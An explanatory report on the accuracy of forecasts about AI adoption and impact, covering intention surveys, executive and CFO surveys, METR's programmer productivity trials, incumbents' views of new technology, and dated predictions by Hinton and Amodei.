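Chance events can also lead to purchases that respondents had not planned, as when a household's old car breaks down or a head office buys AI licences for a branch whose manager had no plans for any. According to Morwitz, people fail to act on an intention more often than they act without one. The 1964 survey still recorded many unplanned purchases because people without plans were so numerous that even a small proportion of them bought many cars. When few respondents say they plan to adopt, unplanned adoptions can outnumber broken plans and make the forecast too low.

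Changes in a product after a survey can lead people to buy more or less of it than they said they would. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a 30% price cut on personal computers, which raises demand among people who answered at the old price. A delayed launch or disappointing quality lowers demand. In *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings*, Infosino (1986) compared ratings collected a few weeks before a launch with later purchases and found that sales also depended significantly on how the seller promoted and distributed the product.

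Recent changes in AI have mostly been improvements, which tends to make forecasts too low. These changes affect many firms at once, so surveying more firms does not average out the error. Asking what a firm would choose today can make the error larger. Manski prefers to ask people what they expect to do, because they can then allow for what they may learn later.

The wish to look modern makes forecasts too high. Sun and Morwitz note that survey respondents often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones. They model each person as having a true intention and a second answer that the person might give regardless of it, and assume that the person reports whichever is higher. Under this assumption, reported intentions are never below true ones, so the exaggeration cannot cancel out across respondents. For AI, early worries about security may have lowered answers instead.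 Careless respondents may also just endorse the status quo, which makes forecasts too low when use is rising.

Comparing the use firms expect with the use they later report may not expose this exaggeration. A manager who overstates the firm's plans in January may also overstate its use in July, which would make the forecast look accurate. Payment records provide a better check, at least for paid products.

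Asking people about a purchase can make them more likely to buy. Sun and Morwitz cite two studies in which people who had taken an intentions survey were more likely to buy than similar people who had not. This raises purchases among respondents, so it can make their forecasts too low or hide their excess optimism. But a researcher who applies respondents' conversion rates to people who were not surveyed will predict too many purchases.

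The BTOS could have the same problem, because the same firms are surveyed repeatedly and both expected and actual use are measured among those that reply. Detecting the effect would require a comparison group of firms that were never asked the questions and whose AI use was measured another way. Few studies of any product have such a group. The effect on consumers was weaker when they already had experience with the product, so any effect on firms should shrink as AI becomes familiar.

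## Can executives and workers predict what AI will do to their own work?

Knowing how AI affects a firm's sales or staffing requires estimating what would have happened without it, which executives mostly do by judgment. Randomized trials can measure the effect directly, but only for narrow kinds of work, such as programming.

### Little effect so far, much more expected

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked the nearly 6,000 executives in their survey how AI had changed employment and productivity (sales per employee) at their firms over the past three years, and how it would change them over the next three. More than 90% reported no effect on employment so far, and 89% reported none on productivity. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years.

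Those shares come from the paper's March 2026 revision. Yotzov and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the February version that "over 80%" of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity, although the body already contained the higher figures. Both sets of numbers may be right, because if 90% of firms saw no effect on jobs and 89% saw none on productivity, the share that saw neither effect could be anywhere from 79% to 89%.

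The averages are less precise than they look because executives chose among five answers, from a large decrease to a large increase, instead of giving percentages. The researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one, meaning more than 5%, as 7.5%. For productivity over the next three years, 60% of executives expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. The 12% who expected a large gain account for 0.9 points (0.12 × 7.5) of the 1.4% average, which is most of it. If their firms gained 15% instead of 7.5%, the average would be 2.3%.

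The executives reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over the last three years and left employment unchanged. Under a no-change forecast, the next three years would bring the same results, but the executives expect nearly five times that productivity gain. Some acceleration is plausible because AI use was still spreading. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The executives' forecast can't be checked until about the end of 2028.

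British executives answered the same questions twice, and the effects they forecast grew larger. In February to April 2025, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, they expected a 1.4% cut, and the productivity gain they expected had risen from 1.5% to 1.9%. They may have learned from using better systems or been influenced by the public mood. Either way, a three-year forecast that changes this much in less than a year should have a wide margin of error.

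### Executives and employees disagree about the past as well

Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions in December 2025. The employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a cut of 1.2%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The paper's own comparison is less direct, because it uses the 0.7% cut expected by executives across four countries. The employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than American executives did, 0.9% compared with 2.3%.

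Executives have better information about jobs than employees do because they set the hiring budget. Among British firms that expected to cut employment and said how, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people, and an employee may not notice a vacancy that never opens. Both groups also have a stake in their answers, since employees want to keep their jobs and executives want to show savings.

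The two groups also disagree about what has already happened. American executives thought AI had lowered employment at their firms by 0.09% over three years, while employees thought it had moderately raised both employment and productivity. Either at least one group misjudged the past, or the two understood the question differently. Different guesses about how AI will develop therefore can't fully explain their disagreement about the future.

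Neither executives nor workers forecast total employment. The headline estimate of 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028 is the sum of what executives expect at their own firms. It leaves out jobs at firms that don't exist yet, and the researchers didn't ask executives to allow for the extra spending that higher productivity could bring. The net loss could therefore be smaller, or total employment could even rise.

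### Finance chiefs report more productivity than their other answers imply

A survey of American finance chiefs makes it possible to compare two answers from the same person. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), around the end of 2025. The CFOs said directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also said how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment. The researchers used the last two answers to work out a second figure:

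implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If a CFO says that AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.5%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 1.5%. But the same CFO might directly report a gain of 3%. The averages below are from the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026), published with the latest version in May.

| Year | Productivity gain reported directly | Gain implied by revenue and staffing answers |
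|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The gain reported directly for 2025 is three times the implied gain. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay before gains show up in revenue. Staff who use AI finish tasks faster, but the firm is still experimenting and training people, and better products take time to sell. Similarly, managers were convinced of the value of computers years before it appeared in productivity statistics. The researchers point out that the gains reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four broad sectors they studied, as they would if revenue lagged by about a year.

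That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the implied figure for 2026 is also a forecast by the same CFOs. The match shows that they expect revenue to catch up. A CFO who overrated AI would probably overrate next year's sales too, which would produce the same pattern.

The gap between reported and implied productivity gains was larger among firms that had invested in AI. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues found that these firms reported gains 2.4 points higher than non-investing firms in the same sector, while their implied gains were only 1.0 point higher. Investing firms have more delayed revenue, but their CFOs also have more spending to justify, so the comparison fits both explanations.

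AI could also have raised output without ever raising revenue by as much. Competition may force a firm to pass its savings on to customers, or staff may spend the time they save on work that nobody pays extra for. The direct answer could then be right even if revenue never catches up.

The delay explanation can be tested when CFOs look back on 2026. If it is right, their revenue and staffing answers should imply a gain of about 1.8%. If the figure is again near 0.6%, a one-year delay can't be the main reason for the gap. Until then, a delay probably explains part of the gap, but the lower figure is the safer estimate of what AI did for revenue per worker in 2025. Even that figure depends on CFOs' opinions about how much of a change in revenue AI caused, so it isn't a measurement.

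The CFOs roughly agree with the American executives in the four-country survey about jobs. Weighted to represent the economy, their answers imply that AI will reduce employment by a little under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000). At that pace, employment would fall by about 1.1% over three years. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any misjudgment that CFOs share.

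### Did firms invest as much as they planned?

The same CFOs gave a forecast that can be checked sooner. In 2025, 58.5% of their firms invested in AI, and 85.4% expected to in 2026. Even if no firm stopped investing, about two-thirds of those that had not invested would have to start within a year. Many had reasons for not investing that do not disappear quickly: 42% of the non-investors considered the technology immature, 36% said their staff lacked training, and 36% had privacy concerns. The new investors would also be first-time buyers, whose plans are usually less reliable.

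However, the threshold for counting as an AI investor is very low. The 2025 figure comes from a yes-or-no question about investment, whereas Baslandze and colleagues counted any planned amount above zero for 2026. About 22% of small firms expected to spend $5,000 or less, which would cover a few subscriptions. A firm can buy those without changing how it works.

Most of the answers came from a quarterly survey by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. Its December release of the first results, The CFO Survey (2025), presented the plan almost as a fact, saying that the proportion of small firms investing in AI would rise greatly in 2026, to about 80%. In March, The CFO Survey (2026) reported that companies were increasing their AI investment and still expected productivity to rise. That supports the direction of the plan, but it does not show how many new firms started investing, because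 the increase could come from firms that had already invested.

Other 2026 surveys test the CFOs' plans only indirectly. *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026) describes a June survey of more than 250 firms, but only in the Richmond Fed's region. In the BTOS, the share of firms using AI rose by about eight percentage points in the year to November 2026, far less than the 27-point rise in investment that the CFOs planned. However, the BTOS mostly reflects very small businesses, while the median firm in the CFO sample had 118 employees. The CFOs' plans cover all of 2026, so a proper test requires asking the same CFOs in early 2027 what they spent.

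### What a good record on sales and prices is worth

Both research teams defend their AI forecasts by pointing to how well executives predict ordinary business results. Baslandze and colleagues compared firms' year-ahead forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs with what the same firms later reported. They plotted one point per industry per year, for 14 industries from 2022 to 2025, and the forecasts corresponded closely to the outcomes. Outside researchers have also found that CFOs' forecasts track later earnings, investment and inflation.

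This record shows that CFOs take the questions seriously and know their businesses, which counts in favor of their answers about AI. But each point is an industry average, which can hide offsetting errors by individual firms. Yotzov and colleagues checked individual firms in their British and American panels and reported fitted slopes of 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. If one firm expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's, its sales grew only about five points faster on average. The forecasts are informative, but they exaggerate the differences between firms. Errors in the survey answers may explain part of this exaggeration.

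Executives also get feedback on their sales and price forecasts that they don't get on their forecasts of AI's effects. A CFO who predicts 6% sales growth sees the result in the accounts a year later and can adjust the next forecast. The accounts don't show how much of that growth came from AI, so the CFO can overestimate AI's contribution every year without finding out.

Executives who forecast well in calm years may also not do so during a sudden change. The CFOs missed the strong recovery in revenue in 2021, after the pandemic downturn, and did reasonably well only from 2022. Many of the AI forecasts also look three years ahead, whereas the record consists of one-year forecasts. Baslandze and colleagues note that companies find it hard to forecast more than a year ahead even in normal times.

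### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Practitioners are closer to the work than any CFO, and programmers have been tested in a way that does not rely on opinion. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. The 16 programmers in the trial worked on large, established software projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average.

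The programmers listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, such as repairs and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether generative AI would be allowed for each task. When it was allowed, programmers could use any AI tools, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute a difference in average completion time between the two groups of tasks to the tools.

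Economists and machine-learning researchers also predicted the result. The table shows each answer as a change in the time a task takes and gives its error relative to the trial's central estimate.

| Who answered | Change in time due to AI | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the trial | 24% less | 43 |
| Programmers, after the trial | 20% less | 39 |
| Economists | 39% less | 58 |
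| Machine-learning researchers | 38% less | 57 |
| Measured result | 19% more | – |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but it slowed the programmers down. The programmers' forecast was the most accurate, so knowing the work helped somewhat. But weeks of experience with the tools changed their estimate by only four percentage points. The trial included few programmers, so the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' estimate after the trial was more than 20 percentage points too favorable.

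A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, so never sees the comparison the researchers made. Typing less may also feel faster, even when the time goes into writing instructions, waiting and checking. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing the rest took time. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. A beginner on an unfamiliar project might have gained from the same tools, so the slowdown does not apply to programming in general.

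The misjudgment matters more than the slowdown for executives' forecasts. If people who had just finished a task could not tell whether AI had saved them time, a CFO who relies on staff reports can't be expected to know whether the firm gained 1.8% or 0.6%. The trial makes it a serious possibility that CFOs overstate their gains, but it doesn't prove this, because it covered different people and a different kind of work.

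### The follow-up lost the tasks where AI helped most

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explained why the results were hard to trust. The data covered 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

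METR's study had a problem because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have been a reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

Leaving out tasks where AI helps lowers the estimated time saving. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the others. The true average saving is 25%. If the programmer submits all five tasks where AI makes no difference but only one where it helps, the experiment will find a saving of about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks were never in the experiment. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on each task.

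METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025, and is not a fair estimate for the tools of late 2026, which are newer than those in either experiment.

The warning about self-assessment holds up better because it depends on people rather than on one generation of software. Programmers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but they might value it for making work more pleasant as well as for saving time. If AI now saves them a lot of time, they are less likely to be wrong about whether it saves time at all. They could still be far off about how much it saves, which employers need to know to plan staffing.

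### Did firms get what they adopted AI for?

Firms' stated reasons for adopting AI are forecasts too, because a manager who buys AI to improve efficiency expects efficiency to improve. In the CFO survey, respondents rated more efficient production as the most important motive, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reducing labor costs averaged 2.0.

In the March version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues compared gains at firms that rated a motive as very or extremely important with gains at other investing firms in the same sector, holding the other motives constant. The table gives the differences for 2025 in percentage points.

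| Motive | Difference in reported productivity gain | Difference in implied productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Production efficiency | +1.1 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Decision-making and management | +1.1 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| New or better products | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Lower labor costs | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

CFOs who wanted efficiency reported that they got it, but their answers on revenue and staffing do not show it. Firms that wanted better products had larger gains both in reported productivity and in the productivity implied by their revenue and staffing. Firms that wanted to reach customers had larger implied gains, but their CFOs did not report higher productivity. Part of this pattern comes from the implied measure, since new customers bring in revenue directly while a faster internal process may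 not. The pattern would also arise if people tended to see the result they had paid for. For 2026, the forecasts of CFOs who wanted efficiency imply a gain one point larger than at other firms, so the next round of answers will help show whether the gains were delayed or the CFOs were being wishful.

Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early users gave for adopting AI with official industry accounts, which don't rely on the adopters' own judgment. The reasons came from the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey and included automating workers' tasks and expanding the range of goods and services. The accounts measure output, inputs and total factor productivity, which is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, the expected results sometimes followed, but in many cases the researchers found no clear link between adopting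 AI and the original motive.

The missing links are not strong evidence that the adopters failed. Earlier studies of the same 2019 survey, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that only about 3% of firms used AI and those firms employed about 13% of workers. If every AI user in a typical industry had cut its workforce by 10% as planned, industry employment would have fallen by only 1.3%, a change the pandemic alone could easily have hidden. Highfill and Samuels acknowledge that their data are too coarse to isolate such effects.

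The clearest link Highfill and Samuels found was that industries where firms had adopted AI for particular purposes used research and development more intensively. They suggest that firms may be planning structural changes that do not yet show up in the outcome data. But industries already expanding their research may also have been the first to try AI, which would produce the link even if AI had contributed nothing to it.

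## Do established firms and professions fail to see new technology coming?

Executives and programmers can misjudge AI even while using it. Critics of insiders often go further and say that people in an established business fail to see a new technology coming at all. They usually cite Kodak, which dominated film photography for a century and went bankrupt in 2012.

An incumbent is a firm or profession already established in a market when a new technology arrives. If incumbents usually underestimate new technologies, a forecaster should adjust incumbents' estimates of AI adoption upward. But a firm can also forecast correctly and still fail, because it did nothing, chose the wrong response or had no good options. Such failures are not a reason to adjust forecasts.

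### Preferring the present is not the same as expecting it to last

Status-quo bias can mean preferring the present state of affairs, or expecting it to last, more than the evidence supports. The classic experiments measured only the preference. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them first-year business students. In one question, students had to choose among four investments for a hypothetical inheritance from a great-uncle. Some inherited cash, while others inherited a portfolio that already had a large holding in one of the four investments and cost almost nothing to change.

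The uncle's holdings influenced the students' choices, though they should not have. Among students who inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who inherited municipal bonds and 21% of those who inherited another investment. These groups were small (the 47% is 9 students out of 19), but the same order appeared in 46 of the questionnaire's 66 comparisons. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports repeating four of the questions, including this one, with more than 600 online participants and finding strong support for the bias in three of the four.

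Participants in the inheritance experiment didn't have to predict anything, and *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* likewise describes status quo bias as a preference for the current state. Such a preference can delay adoption even when a firm's forecast is accurate. One finance director may expect most rivals to use AI within two years and still keep her firm's old software because she dislikes change. Another may adopt just as late because he wrongly expects AI to come to nothing.

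Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested how people respond to forecasts. Before each of two years, students playing the managers of a regional airline read a forecast of that year's business conditions and chose a large or small fleet. They could change fleets between years at no cost. When the bad year was forecast first, 43% chose the large fleet for it, compared with 57% when it came after a good year. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the pattern of people responding to only part of a warning.

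The two meanings can overlap for adopters, because they are forecasting their own decisions. A manager who knows that her firm resists change should predict slow adoption there, and she will often be right.

### What incumbents got wrong

The best-known explanation of why established firms fail comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who studied the computer disk drive makers of the 1970s and 1980s. In his account, a successful firm keeps improving its product for its best customers. A rival sells other people a simpler, cheaper product that those customers do not want, then improves it until it takes over the main market. Christensen called this disruptive innovation. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh are skeptical of the theory, but in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015) they accept that it fits one episode at the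 drive maker Seagate. The company seems to have overlooked the value of the new 3.5-inch drives, and it lost its lead for a time.

A firm in this position will forecast the market wrongly even if it knows exactly what its customers want, because current customers are a poor sample of future buyers. In Christensen's account, the incumbent makes this mistake despite having the technical ability to build the new product.

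Henderson and Clark (1990) argue in *Architectural Innovation* that established firms can miss a new technology because of how they organize their knowledge. A product consists of components and an architecture, which is the way the components work together. In their example, a maker of ceiling fans has a motor group and a blade group, and the engineers in each group have learned what to ask the other and what to ignore. A portable fan uses much the same parts, but they interact differently. The engineers keep asking the old questions and may notice the change only when the product fails.

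Their main evidence comes from photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon chips. The core technology hardly changed from the 1960s to the 1980s, but on four occasions a rearrangement of familiar parts let a newcomer take the lead. Similarly, Xerox invented the core technology of photocopiers but took almost eight years to answer its rivals' small machines, and lost half its market share in that time.

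Firms that make this mistake can see the new product, and some invest heavily in it, but they misjudge its effect because they take it for a minor extension of something they already understand. An accounting firm would make the same mistake if it correctly predicted that its staff would prepare tax returns faster with AI but never considered that clients might use AI to prepare their own.

Managers' beliefs about how a business makes money can also mislead them. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examined this in a case study of Polaroid, the leader in instant photography. According to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Technology & Strategy*, Polaroid anticipated and responded to the move to digital images. But its managers believed that a photography company earns its profit on film, as a razor company does on blades. They had good reason to believe this, since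 sales had grown by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Imperial College London notes that Polaroid and Kodak led digital photography in the 1970s and 1980s. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

If surveyed, Polaroid's managers would therefore have correctly predicted that digital images would become important. Their revenue forecasts for digital products would have deserved much less trust, because they were wrong about who would pay for what.

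### Experts disagreed with most of Christensen's examples

King and Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on 77 cases from his first two books, the second written with Michael Raynor. They questioned about 80 experts, mostly academics and people who had written industry histories, on the cases each knew. They read the theory as having four main elements, and the table shows in how many cases the experts found each one.

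| Element | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the new technology | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered because of it | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) fitted all four elements of the theory, although Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases to illustrate it. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh used the answer that favored the theory. If the four elements were independent, four or five cases would fit all of them by chance, so seven is weak evidence that the elements belong to a single process.

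The result depends heavily on the second element. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) argues that the test should drop this element, because a firm can lose its market without giving customers more than they need. The article would also exclude the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving and apply a stricter definition of failure. One of the study's authors replied that excess improvement is central to the theory because it creates the opening for a cheaper product. The totals show only that between 7 and 47 cases had the other three elements, so dropping the second might help the theory a great deal or not at all. Vázquez Sampere, in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, objects that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. With about one expert per case, a single misjudgment can change how a case is classified, but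 turning 7 cases into a majority would take many errors in the same direction.

Two of the other counts matter more for judging insiders' forecasts. In 30 cases, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded at all. National postal services, for example, had little control over their prices or labor practices and lacked the skills to run an email business. In 29 cases, the incumbents did not flounder. An expert on disk drives said that most managers choose sensibly, and that weak firms often do best by earning what they can from a declining product. A firm's collapse is therefore poor evidence of what its managers expected. The study did not score incumbents' forecasts, however, so it does not prove that they forecast well.

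### Kodak predicted the end of film

Kodak was not among the 77 cases, but it is a famous one. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, interviewed 27 former Kodak decision-makers and compared their memories with documents from the time. As early as 1978, Kodak forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Consumer sales of digital cameras took off in the late 1990s, so Kodak had made a good forecast two decades ahead.

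The popular story about Kodak is partly true. A Kodak engineer completed a portable digital camera in 1975, and the company did not sell it. Managers thought the resolution was too low, the cost was too high, and customers had little interest in viewing photographs on a television. Those were reasonable judgments about that prototype. Kodak later released dozens of digital products, and by the mid-2000s it had the largest share of the digital camera market.

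Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the failure mainly to what Kodak expected to earn. Until the late 1990s, its leaders compared digital projects with film, which was extremely profitable and still growing, so every digital product looked disappointing. The company also kept changing its strategy and its chief executives. A correct forecast for the 2000s was little help in deciding what to sell in 1990. The researchers did find some of the inertia that critics describe. For example, Kodak had an excellent photocopier but hesitated to build a national sales force for a business that worked differently from film.

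Better foresight might not have saved Kodak either, because digital cameras never offered profits like those from film. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, compares Kodak with its rival Fujifilm, which survived by using its chemical expertise to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. Digital cameras make up only about 5% of Fujifilm's business.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

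Anecdotes about incumbents that failed to foresee a new technology cannot show how often incumbents fail this way, even if every anecdote is accurate. Suppose insiders dismiss 100 new technologies and 90 of them fail. The insiders were right about 90, but business books describe only the other ten, so a reader concludes that insiders always underestimate change. A forecaster who raised insiders' estimates because of those stories would usually make them less accurate.

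In some of the forgotten cases, an insider was right and a famous outsider was wrong. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that disk drive companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives and that newcomers would displace firms that stayed with the 2.5-inch size. Gary Marks, the vice president for disk drive marketing at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed. Christensen and Bower replied that he was making the mistake they had warned about. Twenty years later, according to King and Baatartogtokh, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives.

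Insiders also expect too much of new technology, which rarely makes a memorable story. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, returned to the machines that print circuits on chips. From 1977 onward, industry experts confidently predicted that X-rays or electron beams would soon replace light in these machines. They based the prediction on a formula for the smallest detail a machine can print:

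resolution = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures lens size, and *k* depends on the optics and on the chip's light-sensitive coating. The experts took *k* to be 1.0, the numerical aperture to be at most about 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength of light to be 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimeter). These values give a limit of 1.44 microns. They ruled out bigger lenses because these keep a thinner layer in focus, and chip makers then needed a thick one.

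The formula was correct, but the inputs changed. Lens makers built lenses with numerical apertures above 0.4, chip makers learned to work with a thinner layer in focus, and better coatings helped bring *k* down to 0.8. With an aperture of 0.43, the same wavelength gives a limit of about 0.45 microns, less than a third of the old limit. Optical lithography still dominated the industry in 1994, by which time IBM had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray machines.

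Henderson's explanation resembles the one she and Clark gave for the opposite error. Years of small improvements had led engineers to treat the lenses and working practices of the day as permanent, so they mistook current performance for a physical limit. Insiders in this industry missed modest changes that overturned the market and also predicted a radical change that did not come, so adjusting their forecasts in a single direction would not have fixed both errors.

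### The outsider who told radiologists to stop training

Outsiders have also been wrong about medical imaging. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation-based imaging. The head of medical imaging at a major American hospital later told King and Baatartogtokh that there was "no chance" of this in the foreseeable future.

A much better-known forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Hinton then worked part-time for Google, so he was building AI but did not work in radiology. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions,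 quotes him from a University of Alabama at Birmingham article of December 2022, so the quotation is second-hand, but it contains a claim and a date.

The website grades the forecast as a miss. It cites a count by the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute in which the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, or about 1.8% a year. It also cites a 2025 article describing a significant shortage of radiologists. The count starts two years before the forecast and ends two years after its deadline, so it does not isolate the five years Hinton named, but it would still have shown a mass replacement of radiologists by 2021.

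Hinton's prediction, however, was about capability, so employment figures cannot test it. A program might find tumors on scans more reliably than a radiologist while the profession kept growing, because radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and because faster reading may lead hospitals to order more scans. His advice to stop training radiologists assumed that better software would reduce the need for them, and that assumption was the weak part of his argument.

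Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened an existing staff shortage. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021. If 3% of radiologists retire each year, the workforce would have been about 14% smaller by 2026. The advice would still have been bad even if Hinton's forecast about capability had come true five years late.

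The number of working radiologists can't establish that the profession understood AI better, because very different expectations of the technology led to the same forecast of jobs. In 2016, a radiologist who thought AI would never be useful and one who expected it to become a routine assistant would both have predicted that the profession would survive. To tell which of them understood the technology, we would need their dated forecasts of AI use and a later measure of that use. A shortage of radiologists in 2025 doesn't provide that measure, since it could occur with AI used on every scan or on hardly any.

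Hinton's forecast is also a selected case. The website's stated aim is to log the loudest public predictions about AI, and only one of the five predictions it had resolved by August 2026 came true. Bold forecasts with short deadlines attract attention and often fail, so the site's record does not represent outsiders or builders in general.

### Have professions expected too little from AI?

Practitioners in older trades have sometimes been wrongly skeptical of new technology. A historian of publishing told King and Baatartogtokh that managers of photo-offset printing firms had doubted that digital printing would ever be fast and good enough to compete. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because the meat was frozen and their own attempts to sell frozen beef had failed. Their experience with an earlier product misled them about a new one, and practitioners who tried a weak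 AI system years ago could easily make the same mistake. But these accounts come from historians looking back, not from recorded and scored forecasts.

Translation and programming are natural places to look for this error, because AI can now do much of the core work in both. Lost jobs or lower pay would not prove it, since a profession may have seen its losses coming. The METR trial did test programmers' forecasts, and they had expected too much from AI. The American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues may turn out to have underestimated AI's effect on jobs, but their forecasts run until the end of 2028 and can't be fully checked before then.

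Later surveys can also hide a profession's forecasting mistakes, because people who lose their work to AI often leave the profession and are no longer surveyed. Suppose that in 2022, 20% of 1,000 translators said AI would take most of their work within four years. By 2026, it has done so for 370 of them, of whom 300 have left the profession and 70 still translate. A survey of the 700 remaining translators would show that 10% had lost most of their work, so the 2022 forecast would look too pessimistic. But 37% of the original group had lost most of their work, so the translators had underestimated AI's effect.

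Some professions can make their own forecasts come true. When King and Baatartogtokh wrote, the American Bar Association limited how many hours of online courses a law school could offer without losing its accreditation. A law professor who predicted slow growth in online legal training could have been right without knowing anything about the technology. Such a forecast can fail as soon as regulators, courts or the profession changes the rule.

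## How have AI company leaders' forecasts held up?

AI company leaders make some of the most widely quoted forecasts of AI, and they often attach dates to them. Several of those dates have passed, but the forecasts are still hard to check because people speaking on a stage or a podcast rarely define what they are predicting. A 2025 forecast about programming by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows how much the definition matters.

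### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In a talk on March 10, 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first deadline was September 10, 2025, and the second was March 10, 2026.

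He did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code produced.

For Anthropic's own code, the forecast came true late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code (code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase) before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In between, about seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share at around 50%, partly from conversations with Anthropic employees. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote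 more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026.

Amodei had allowed at most six months for the change. If Claude's share passed 90% between May and September 2026, the change took 15 to 18 months, so his forecast was about 9 to 12 months too early. The measures don't match perfectly because, as Montoro points out, Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that doubted the forecast, had expected the change to take 9 to 15 months, so it was probably a little early too.

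A forecast of no change would have been no more accurate than Amodei's at the deadline. In early 2025, it would have put Claude's share at about 3%, roughly 47 points below the autumn estimate of 50%. Amodei's forecast of 90% was 40 points above that estimate.

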